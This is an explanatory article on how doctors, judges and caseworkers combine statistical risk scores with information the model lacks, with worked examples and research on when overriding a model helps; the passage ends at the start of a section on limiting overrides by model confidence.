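# How people combine a model's output with information the model lacks: never, always or case-by-case use, and coarse human signals

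## A model's score and what only the human knows

Doctors in emergency departments often work with a risk score, which a statistical model computes from the patient's record to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (2026) uses a typical set of inputs: demographic details, how the patient arrived, the chief complaint, the urgency level from triage, mental status, vital signs, a pain score and existing illnesses. The patient can tell the doctor things that are not on this list, such as how long the symptoms went on before anybody decided to go to hospital, which matters because a long delay can make a moderate problem dangerous.

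The doctor now has to combine the score and the delay into one judgement. The doctor can follow the score and ignore the delay, raise the estimate for every patient who came late, or raise it only for some of them. It is not obvious which works best, because the score may already reflect part of the delay through other information in the record. Loan officers and judges who work with risk scores face the same difficulty, and researchers have developed formal models of how people handle it.

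Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, put the emergency-room case into such a model. Their imaginary score uses recorded data on diabetes, cardiovascular disease, race and income, while only the doctor knows how long the patient took to arrive. Race and income have no direct effect on risk in this population, but they are correlated with late arrival, so a model that lacks the arrival time can use them to predict better. The researchers used the case in a simulation, where they trained a score to suit doctors who would adjust it.

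### What counts as side information

Side information, which some researchers call private information, is anything the human knows that helps predict the outcome and that the model did not use. What counts as side information depends on the model. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which rates patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut on nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and liver disease. The score does not include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. If the hospital's record lists the patient's medicines, a new model could use them, and they would no longer be side information for that model. If the patient has hardly seen a doctor before, the record may not mention the medicines, and the doctor can then learn about them only through conversation.

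People easily mistake other things for side information, especially better judgement of the same data. An experienced doctor may read a blood pressure and a pulse together in a way that a simple points system cannot, and so beat the score without knowing anything extra. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) lists access to different information under a decision-maker's input, and different ways of handling that input under internal processing. This distinction matters in practice because a more flexible model can match the doctor's judgement of the record, but it cannot use a fact that is missing from the record.

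*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) points out that no calculation on the record can separate two patients whose records are identical, so a doctor who reliably separates them must be using something else. The 2023 study had already tested this idea on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine inputs to the score, then swapped the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair. If the doctors had no information beyond the nine inputs, a swap should improve the decisions about as often as it worsens them. Swapping made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. It made no difference in the rest, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. This is strong evidence that the doctors had side information relative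 to the score, though it does not identify what they knew, and some of it may have been elsewhere in the hospital's files.

Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this. An admission counted as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment, died or returned within 30 days. By this measure, the doctors were right for 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right for 79%. Alur and colleagues also use an algebraic example to show how this can happen. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded one and random noise. The algorithm uses the exact value of the recorded quantity. The expert notices only whether each quantity is above or below zero, and adds some random error. The expert can easily be less accurate overall and still have information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded quantity.

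Part of the doctors' low accuracy may be put down to their having a different goal. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of the bad outcomes. This caught 99% of the patients who did, against 73% for the rule with the cut-off at 7. Someone who thinks a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital will admit many patients, even without extra knowledge about them, and will look inaccurate on a measure that counts both mistakes equally. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a banker who cares about keeping a good relationship with a client as well as about whether the client will repay. Concern for the relationship may change the loan decision, but it does not help forecast repayment.

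Finally, a person can depart from a score through random error, by reacting to a fact that the model lacks but that has no bearing on the outcome. Alur and colleagues cite work by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team had unexpectedly lost. The match result doesn't help predict whether the young person in court will reoffend, so it isn't side information, even though a model of reoffending would lack it. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict what judges would decide instead of what defendants would do, and concluded that a key problem was judges responding to noise as if it were signal. A person's departure from a score is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the person knows something useful that the model lacks.

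### Meehl's broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl first stated the problem clearly in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a clinician's informal judgement or a statistical formula better predicts what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, when both are given the same data. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that the formula was seldom worse under this condition and often much better. Later reviews had similar results. In one that covered 136 predictions, mechanical methods were clearly better than clinicians in 46%, about level in 48%, and clearly worse in less than 6%.

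In a famous example of when to override a model, a table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any given Friday. This Friday, an observer who knows that Glotz has a broken leg should put the chance near zero, despite the table.

Meehl did not deny that clinicians can notice such things, but replied that their guesses must be judged the same way as the formula's, by their success rate over many cases. Recht thinks this test almost guarantees that the formula will win. People with the same recorded data form one group, and if the future resembles the past, the prediction that did best on average for that group before will do best again. This reasoning is sound as long as nobody can see any difference within the group. A broken leg is such a difference, but a rare one. If Glotz breaks a leg once in ten years, the observer has an advantage on only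 a handful of about five hundred Fridays, which will hardly change the average.

The broken leg is an easier case than the emergency room for two reasons. It is decisive, so the observer can discard the formula's answer instead of working out how far to adjust it. A record of cinema visits also gives no hint of the leg, so there is no danger of counting it twice. Every emergency patient, by contrast, has some delay, which usually changes the risk by a moderate amount, and the score may already reflect part of that delay through race and income.

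### Notation and rules of use

The recorded features are x, and the model output f(x) is the score, prediction or recommendation the human sees. The side information s is what the human knows and the model lacks, and the outcome is y. The human turns f(x) and s into a final judgement h(f(x), s), where h is whatever that person does with the two. A loss function assigns a penalty to each combination of judgement and outcome. The expected loss is the average penalty over all cases, and it measures how well the person and model perform together.

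The loss is calculated from the final judgement, not from f(x). A score can therefore be excellent on its own and still lead to poor decisions if it doesn't suit how people use it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses different notation for much the same set-up. A human with private information H receives a signal A from an AI system and applies a decision rule to both. H is broader than s because it covers everything the human knows about the case, including evidence the AI system also used.

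The function h could in principle be anything. Most of the discussion concerns three simple forms, called rules of use here:

- **Never rule:** the human follows the model output and ignores the side information, so h = f(x).
- **Always rule:** the human adds the side information to the output in every case and at full weight, so h = f(x) + s.
- **State-dependent rule:** whether, or how strongly, the human uses the side information depends on the case, the model or the signal itself, so h = f(x) + g·s, where the weight g can change from case to case.

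All three describe how people behave and are not recommendations. The correct adjustment depends on how much of s the score already contains, and it may not match any of them.

The human's side information may also be noisy or coarse. A noisy signal equals the true value plus a random error, and a coarse signal merges several distinct values into one category. The recorded length of a patient's delay can be both noisy and coarse. In *Prediction of Early Hospital Admission (≤24 Hours) After Stroke Using Machine Learning* (2026), a study of stroke patients in China, the time at which symptoms began generally came from the patient or family, who may misremember it. The researchers then sorted the delays into two classes, up to 24 hours and longer, which suited their purpose but puts a patient who waited 25 hours together with one who waited four days.

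### A running example

The following numbers are illustrative and simplified from the emergency-room case of Hilgard and colleagues. Each patient gets five independent fair coin tosses, each counted as 0 or 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Available to |
|---|---|---|
| c | cardiovascular disease | model |
| d | diabetes | model |
| r | race: 1 for a group that tends to arrive later | model |
| i | income: 1 for a low income, which also tends to delay arrival | model |
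| e | the part of the delay that the record gives no hint of | neither, taken alone |
| s = r + i + e | length of the delay, from 0 to 3 | doctor |
| y = c + d + s | true risk, from 0 to 5 | nobody in advance |

The delay s averages 1.5. It is 0 for one patient in eight, 1 for three in eight, 2 for three in eight, and 3 for one in eight. Race and income affect the risk only through the delay. This makes them proxies, which are features that a model uses because they correlate with the side information, even though they do not directly produce the outcome.

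The full model uses all four recorded features and predicts c + d + r + i + 0.5, where 0.5 is the average value of e, which is missing from the record. The reduced model leaves out the proxies and predicts c + d plus a constant. If the score must be used alone, the right constant is 1.5, the average delay, but a designer who expects the doctor to add something may prefer a different constant.

Suppose a patient has cardiovascular disease but no diabetes, and r, i and e are all 1. The delay is 3 and the true risk is 4. The full model gives 3.5, and the reduced model with its constant at 1.5 gives 2.5. A doctor who sees either score also knows that s = 3. The doctor would need to correct the two scores differently, because the full model's score already includes the two units of delay from race and income, while the reduced model's score includes only an average patient's delay.

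A coarse version of s is easy to build. One of the simulated doctors in Hilgard and colleagues can only distinguish short delays from long ones. It treats 0 and 1 as 0, and 2 and 3 as 2.

The original simulation was more complicated than the five-coin example. It drew the delay from a bell curve centred on r + i and rounded it to a whole number between 0 and 3, and its recorded features were correlated. It also scored the doctors on whether they correctly placed a patient above or below a risk of 3. The coin example is less realistic, but anyone can check its results by hand.

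The loss in the running example is squared error, the square of the difference between the final judgement and the patient's true risk. Its average over all patients is the mean squared error, and lower is better. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses the same measure in its model of a human signal and an AI signal, and notes that forecasters know it as the Brier score. Because errors are squared, being off by 2 counts four times as much as being off by 1. Squaring also makes the average of an unknown quantity the best single guess about it, which is why the full model fills in 0.5 for e. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally. This is reasonable for an estimate of risk, although the doctors who admitted 86% of their patients plainly did not weigh the two kinds of error equally when deciding whom to admit.

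Someone who knows nothing about any patient and always guesses the average risk, 2.5, has a mean squared error of 1.25. Out of 32 equally likely patients, 20 have a true risk of 2 or 3 and give a squared error of 0.25 each. Another 10 have a risk of 1 or 4 and give 2.25 each, and the last 2, at 0 and 5, give 6.25 each. The total is 40, which divided by 32 is 1.25. Someone who knew c, d and s for every patient would have an error of 0, since the three add up to the true risk.

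## When side information should change the decision

Judging how well a doctor uses the delay requires knowing the best result anyone could get from the same score and delay. Theorists work this out by imagining an ideal decision-maker who combines the two by correct probabilistic reasoning. Nobody with the same information can beat this benchmark on average, so the gap between its results and a doctor's shows how much the doctor loses by using information badly rather than by lacking it.

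### What a signal is worth

Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as the fall in expected loss when someone uses it optimally. They start from a person who knows nothing about the individual case and gives the best single answer to everybody. If L₀ is that person's expected loss, and L(S) is the lowest expected loss anyone can reach after seeing the signal S, the value of S is

v(S) = L₀ − L(S).

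This can't be negative, because an ideal agent can always ignore a useless signal. In the running example L₀ is 1.25, the error from guessing 2.5 for every patient. Someone who knows only the delay should guess s + 1, because the two diseases contribute 1 on average. The remaining error is 0.5, so the delay alone is worth 0.75.

The doctor already has a score, however, so what matters is how much the delay adds to it. This is the marginal value of the side information:

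v(f(x), s) − v(f(x)).

Amin and colleagues state the formula for the opposite case, adding an AI's signal to what a human knows, but it applies in both directions. Here are the values for the running example.

| What the ideal agent sees | Lowest possible error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.25 | 0 |
| delay | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| reduced model's score | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| reduced model's score and delay | 0 | 1.25 |
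| full model's score | 0.25 | 1 |
| full model's score and delay | 0.1125 | 1.1375 |
| full model's score, delay and patient's record | 0 | 1.25 |

The delay is worth 0.75 when combined with the reduced model, the same as it is worth alone. It is worth at most 0.25 when combined with the full model, because that model already infers the rest from race and income. Only someone who can also see the patient's record can gain even that much, for a reason explained below.

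More information never hurts an ideal agent. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies this to a designer who must choose which features of a case to show a person, without knowing what else that person knows. Private information can only lower an ideal user's expected squared error, so the worst case is a user who has none. The designer therefore gets the best worst-case guarantee by choosing the features that are optimal for that user. The guarantee does not extend to real people, who can do worse after learning something true.

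### Strong signals that add nothing, and weak ones that add much

How useful a signal is on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other information. Suppose a doctor knows only r + i, the part of the delay associated with race and income. Used alone, this would cut the error by 0.5. Added to the full model's score, it would not cut the error at all, because the model already uses both features. Amin and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert. It may be very useful to someone who can't read X-rays but add almost nothing to what the expert sees.

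The opposite can happen with a rare disease. In another of their examples, one person in 1,000 has the disease. The AI flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. The doctor's examination is equally accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the AI's. Out of a million people, either method alone would flag 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy, so a flagged person has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If treatment makes sense only above, say, 50%, a single flag never changes what the doctor does and so has no value. The people flagged by both methods include 490 who are ill and about 100 who are healthy, so their chance of being ill is 83.1% and the doctor would treat them.

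The treatment threshold makes this contrast sharper, but the effect doesn't depend on it. If the task were to state the probability of illness, with squared error as the loss, one flag would remove about 4.5% of the error and the two together about 41.5%. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a signal's marginal value to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards, so a ranking of AI systems by their accuracy when used alone may not match their ranking as assistants. Likewise, the value of the doctor's information on its own may not match its value when added to the AI's output.

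### Adding only the unexpected part

How should a doctor adjust the score for a particular patient? Suppose the outcome is the sum of something that depends on the record, a(x), and the side information:

y = a(x) + s.

A model that never sees s does best by filling in its average among patients with the same record, which is written E[s | x]. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore aims at

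f(x) = a(x) + E[s | x].

The doctor knows s and wants a(x) + s. Subtracting one from the other gives the correct adjustment:

s − E[s | x].

The doctor should add only the part of the delay that was unexpected given the record, because adding all of s would count the expected part twice.

For the full model in the running example, the expected delay is r + i + 0.5, so the correct adjustment is s − r − i − 0.5. This equals +0.5 when e is 1 and −0.5 when e is 0, and it reduces the full model's error from 0.25 to 0. The patient from the previous section had a score of 3.5 and a delay of 3, while the expected delay was 2.5. The doctor should therefore add 0.5 to the score, which gives the true risk of 4.

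The doctor should compare a patient's delay with the delay the model assumed for that patient, not with the average of 1.5 units. If a low-income patient from the late-arriving group waited 2 units, the delay was longer than average but shorter than the 2.5 the model had assumed, so the doctor should lower the score by 0.5. If a patient with neither characteristic waited 1 unit, the delay was shorter than average but longer than the 0.5 the model had assumed, so the doctor should raise the score by 0.5. A doctor who raised scores for longer-than-average delays and lowered them for shorter ones would adjust both patients' scores in the wrong direction.

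Under the reduced model, which excludes race and income, the expected delay is 1.5 for everyone and the correct adjustment is s − 1.5.

The rule also works when a unit of side information adds more or less than one unit of risk. If each unit of delay adds b units of risk, the adjustment is b times the unexpected part of the delay, and b may vary with the record. If delay harmed only patients with cardiovascular disease, b would be 0 for everyone else, and the doctor should not adjust their scores for it. The rule also assumes that the score is right on average for patients with a given record. If it is too high for some of them, the doctor has to correct that separately.

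Amin and colleagues arrive at the same idea in a different model, where the human and the AI each average noisy cues from a common pool. They split the AI's signal into a part that the human's signal already predicts and a remainder, called the innovation, which provides all of the AI's marginal value.

They also show how an imperfect adjustment reduces the benefit of a new signal. For squared error and some related losses, the benefit a person actually gets is the signal's marginal value minus a penalty. With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's answer and the benchmark's. For a doctor with the full score, the record and the delay, the benefit is 0.25 minus that penalty. A doctor who makes only half the correct adjustment is off by 0.25 for every patient, which squares to 0.0625, and still gets three-quarters of the possible benefit. A doctor who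 makes twice the correct adjustment is off by 0.5 every time and gets no benefit, and adjusting by more than that is worse than leaving the score alone.

### What the doctor has to know

Amin and colleagues point out that combining two signals optimally requires complete knowledge of how reliable each one is and how they depend on each other, and that people in most real settings know far less. The additive case is simpler, but the doctor still needs to know which features the model used, how those features relate to the delay, what their values are for this patient, and how much each unit of delay adds to the risk.

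Suppose a doctor knows that the average delay is 1.5 but doesn't know that the full model uses race and income. The doctor assumes that the model used 1.5 for everyone, and adds s − 1.5. The answer is then off by r + i − 1, and the mean squared error is 0.5. This is twice the error of the score alone, even though the doctor has true information about every patient and subtracting the average is sensible. A doctor who makes the reverse mistake, believing that the reduced model uses race and income, also gets an error of 0.5. That is lower than the reduced score's error of 0.75, but the correct adjustment would have brought it to 0.

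The doctor needs only a fairly rough idea of how the features relate to the delay. A low income actually adds one unit to the expected delay, and so does membership of the late-arriving group. If the doctor believes that each adds only half a unit, but has the overall average right, the error is 0.125, half that of the score alone. Adjusting for the delay beats ignoring it as long as the doctor thinks each feature adds between about 0.3 and 1.7 units. A doctor who knows that low-income patients tend to come late, and that the model has taken this into account, can therefore improve on the score without exact figures.

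The doctor also has to look at the record, because the score alone doesn't show where its points came from. Suppose the full model gives 2.5 and the delay is 1. The patient may have both diseases and no characteristics that predict delay, with a true risk of 3, but is four times as likely to have one disease and one such characteristic, with a true risk of 2. From the score and the delay alone, the best estimate is 2.2, which is wrong in both cases. Cases like this account for the error of 0.1125 in the table and reduce the marginal value of the delay from 0.25 to 0.1375.

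A real doctor could meet some of these requirements more easily than others. The features are easy to look up for a published points system such as the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. This is harder for a model with dozens of inputs, some of which may be proxies for delay that nobody has noticed, such as whether the patient came by ambulance. A doctor with enough time can look up a particular patient's values. Doctors also learn from training and experience roughly how much delay matters for a given condition.

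The expected delay for a patient with a given record is probably the hardest to know. A hospital could calculate it from records of past delays, but if it routinely recorded delays, it could give them to the model, and they would no longer be side information. So the doctor will usually have to estimate it from memory. Hilgard and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their simulation by assuming that doctors are broadly aware of these correlations and can see the weight the model puts on each feature.

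### Testing whether people have useful side information

All this assumes that the doctor knows something useful that the model doesn't, which may not be true. Comparing the doctor's accuracy with the model's isn't enough to find out, as the bleeding study showed.

The swap test from 2023 instead compares patients with matching records. To see whether luck could explain its result, Alur and colleagues randomly swapped or kept the doctors' decisions in each pair, with even odds, and counted how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the originals over 1,000 repetitions. This happened less than once in 1,000 times with 500 pairs or more, but about 6% of the time with 100 pairs, because only six of the possible swaps made any difference.

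The test needs patients with identical or nearly identical records, and these become scarce as records get longer. Even with nine inputs, Alur and colleagues found 669 combinations among 2,893 of the bleeding patients, and most groups had only a few members. That was enough to show that doctors knew something on average, but not which patients they knew it about. Grouping patients by Glasgow-Blatchford Score gives larger groups, and in most of them the doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes. But this shows only that the doctors added information beyond that score, and a better model of the same data might have matched them.

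Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) offer a compromise in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. An analyst first chooses a class of feasible models, such as all small decision trees. A group of cases is algorithmically indistinguishable if no model in the class can usefully predict how outcomes differ within the group, even if the cases have quite different records. Formally, for every model f in the class, the covariance between f(x) and the outcome within the group must have an absolute value of at most α, where α is small.

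The analyst then checks whether human predictions still track outcomes inside each group. If they do, a straight-line formula that predicts the outcome from the human's prediction will beat every model in the class. No model can improve on the group average by more than 2α in squared error, because its predictions hardly vary with the outcome. The formula improves on the average by the squared covariance between the human's prediction and the outcome, divided by the variance of the prediction. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the improvement is at least four times the squared covariance. If the covariance is zero, the formula gives the human's prediction no weight.

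Alur and colleagues applied this to the bleeding patients. Their class contained all decision trees up to three levels deep that used the nine inputs and the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. They used 2,893 patients to define seven groups of indistinguishable cases, ordered by risk, and tested the doctors' decisions on the other 724. The decisions to admit or discharge still tracked outcomes within the groups, most clearly in the fourth. In the highest-risk group, the doctors admitted everyone, so their decisions could not add any information.

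Using the doctors' decisions as well as each group's average outcome reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One likely reason is that the doctors admitted most patients, so an analyst learns little from an admission. A doctor's full opinion might be more informative than the yes or no that the hospital recorded.

The researchers also considered policies that, for each group, would admit everybody, discharge everybody or leave the decision to the doctor. One policy left only the fourth group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It would have admitted 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, compared with 77.0% under the doctors. But it would have admitted only 97.4% of those with a bad outcome, and guidelines call for at least 99%. The doctors' information was therefore useful for some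 patients, but this policy wouldn't be safe enough to adopt.

A positive result may mean only that people read the same data in a way that no model in the class can, not that they have side information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah's study compared how well radiologists and eight algorithms detected a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. In 148 of the images, every algorithm reported a collapse. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in this group, but missed 16% of those who had the condition. The radiologists had seen only the X-ray, like the algorithms, so a better algorithm might do the same. The study also took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so some of the apparent skill may be habits that radiologists share.

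In another of their experiments, people did have information the algorithms lacked. They looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded, while the algorithms received only 33 features taken from each photograph. The best-trained people were right 67.3% of the time and the best model 72.2%, but people's guesses still correlated with success among groups the models could not distinguish.

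A different problem arises when the decision affects the outcome. In the bleeding study, one of the bad outcomes was needing urgent treatment in hospital, which only an admitted patient can receive. Doctors could look well informed partly because admitting patients made the treatment possible. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decided on the treatment, and that patients wrongly sent home would show up as readmissions or deaths. These points reduce the problem but probably don't remove it.

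These tests detect whether people add information but don't measure how much it is worth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate its value in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They train one predictor on the AI's output alone and another on both the AI's output and the human's own decision. They then find the best action under each predictor and compare the average results. If both predictors give accurate probabilities, the difference estimates the marginal value defined above.

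The method assumes that people's decisions reflect what they know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes the same assumption when it uses decisions as a stand-in for unrecorded private information. None of these methods can detect information that never affects a decision. If a doctor asks every patient about the delay and then ignores the answer, the estimated value of the doctor's information may be zero, however much using the answer could have improved the score.

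## Never using side information

Under the never rule, the final judgement equals the model output for every value of the side information. A doctor who follows this rule gives two patients with the same score the same estimate of risk, even if one arrived within the hour and the other after four days. A doctor who adds a point to every score out of caution also ignores the delay, but breaks the rule because the final estimate differs from the score.

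A doctor follows the never rule only if they have side information and disregard it. If a patient arrives alone and unconscious, the doctor can't learn the delay. Another doctor could learn it but never asks. Neither is following the never rule, though they are easy to confuse with a doctor who hears the answer and disregards it, because all three end up with the score as their estimate. Guidance on how much to add for a long delay might help the doctor who disregards the answer, but it doesn't help one who never asks.

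*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error in automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as pilots may do when they rely on cockpit alerts instead of checking for themselves. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without taking into account information that contradicts it.

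People with no side information don't always follow the model either. In an experiment by Hilgard and colleagues, online workers used a model's predictions to decide whether to approve loan applications. The model alone was right for 73% of loans and the workers for about 70%, so some workers must have departed from the predictions, although they had no information about the applicants that the model lacked.

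### What the rule costs in the running example

A doctor who follows the full model's score is off by 0.5 for every patient, so the mean squared error is 0.25. A doctor who follows the reduced model with its constant at 1.5 is off by 0.5 for three patients in four and by 1.5 for the fourth, which gives a mean squared error of 0.75.

If only accuracy matters, this doctor should have the full model, including the proxies. When h = f(x), the combined system's loss is the model's loss, so the best model for the doctor is the one that predicts best by itself. Hilgard and colleagues found the same in their simulation, where doctors who never used the delay classified 89.1% of patients correctly whether they had an ordinary model or one trained to suit them.

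A designer who wrongly expects the doctor to use the delay can cause much larger errors. If the designer thinks the doctor will add all of s, they might set the reduced model's constant to 0. If the doctor then adds nothing, every estimate is too low by the full length of the delay and the error rises to 3, compared with 1.25 from guessing 2.5 for every patient.

The never rule gives up all of the delay's marginal value. It may still be the best rule a real doctor can manage, because misusing the delay can be worse than ignoring it, as it was for the doctor who corrected the full model's score for the average delay. Some researchers believe this is usually the case.

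### The argument for barring overrides

An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The argument for an organisation to forbid all overrides is that they are, on average, less accurate than the recommendations they replace, and that people can't tell in advance which ones are good. Both premises are necessary, because people who could recognise their good overrides could make only those. And if overrides were more accurate on average, allowing them would improve accuracy even if nobody could tell which ones were good.

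The argument for never using side information goes back to Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas. But a clinician who is less accurate than a formula when working alone might still improve on its answer after seeing it. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl considered this possibility in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science*. In the few studies they could find, clinicians who saw the formula's conclusion and were free to override it would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's explanation was that clinicians see too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. They also thought that clinicians who overrode the formula less often might outperform it, but that nobody had studied this adequately.

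### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested both premises on 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided whether to release each defendant before trial. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant a missed court date or a new arrest. They received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless and whether a court officer thought the defendant might threaten a witness. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

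A judge may override the algorithm to release more or fewer people, or because they disagree with it about who is risky. Only the disagreement about risk is relevant to accuracy, so the researchers held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those released with misconduct among the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases a different share of them, gets the same result as the algorithm in this comparison.

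Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved, so the researchers had to estimate it. Cases reached the judges more or less at random within each shift, so all the judges faced similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone. The researchers took all the defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often the whole group would commit misconduct. Repeating this for a range of risk scores gave the algorithm's expected results at each release rate.

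Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than random release at the same rate. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody. The detained people were therefore probably less risky, on average, than those released. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests or weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost, so a special concern about serious crime doesn't explain them.

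This strongly supports the first premise, at least in a court where judges had little information. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A doctor who can question a patient about the delay is in a better position.

The second premise has weaker support, because the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Their success doesn't seem to be luck, since judges' performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half, after adjustment for statistical noise.

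Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups to find out what the better ones did differently. The higher-skill group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it was larger than the 10% who beat the algorithm. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. The researchers then trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded data alone. The higher-skill judges did better than the new algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they had useful side information, while the lower-skill judges did worse than the predictions of theirs. The lower-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, and became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after someone else on release committed a serious violent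 offence. In a survey, the higher-skill judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the lower-skill judges to demographic factors such as race.

Some people can evidently tell when to override a model, but their employer may have trouble identifying them. A court couldn't reliably restrict overrides to its better judges, because the estimates of individual judges' skill are too imprecise. Experience, gender and political party didn't predict skill either. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the higher-skill group.

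Judges also sometimes choose to follow the algorithm more closely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, and that misconduct changed little. This change was temporary and affected mainly one type of recommendation, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a complete ban on overrides.

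### When the score is wrong or incomplete

A ban on overrides also assumes that the score is calculated as its designers intended, which was not always true in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values into the model, often zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores in a dataset of 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores shown to workers.

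Most of the scores were right or nearly right. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. Workers who followed the never rule would have treated these cases alike. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Within the same range, more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

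The workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. There, a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child would have to leave home flagged the case for a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The workers' side information was unusual because the model was supposed to have it too. The fault kept the correct family history from the model, but the workers could still look it up in the county's records. They could have reached the right decision by reading the file or listening to the caller, without noticing anything wrong with the score. The study doesn't show that their overrides were better than correct scores, because it mostly treats the recalculated score as the right answer. But it does show that under the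 never rule nobody corrects the model when it breaks, which the bail study could not show. All these workers had learned to screen calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people who start work with the score in place may not develop the same skill.

In other jobs, the score doesn't indicate what action to take. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University, whose software estimated each student's academic risk. The software could identify a student in difficulty, but the adviser had to choose among 20 types of help, such as changing a schedule or sending the student to an instructor. One student had a medical condition that made long walks impossible, and the adviser worked out a timetable with classrooms close together. An adviser who ignored everything outside the record could not have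 done this.

The data came from a randomised trial with 1,037 students, half of whom received the special advising. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with that half and logged what they did. The researchers adapted the swap test of Alur and colleagues to check whether, among students with similar records, the advisers' actions were related to later grades or to staying in college. The relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level for five types of help. These made up about two-thirds of all the help the advisers gave, and Schechtman and colleagues call this help plausibly "expertly targeted".

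By their definition, help is expertly targeted only if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of something outside the record, and it works better because of that choice. They prove that no analysis of records, actions and outcomes alone can establish all this, so a type of help that passes the test is only plausibly expertly targeted. It could also pass because it benefits everyone, or because advisers give it to students who are already in trouble. The advisers' written notes mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances, which makes expert targeting more likely. The trial also found that the special advising raised graduation rates by 7%, but that is the effect of the whole programme, including the software and the extra meetings.

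### Barring overrides only where the model is confident

An organisation can apply the never rule to some cases and leave the rest to people, using the model's output to divide them. This gets round the second premise, because nobody has to recognise a good override in an individual case.

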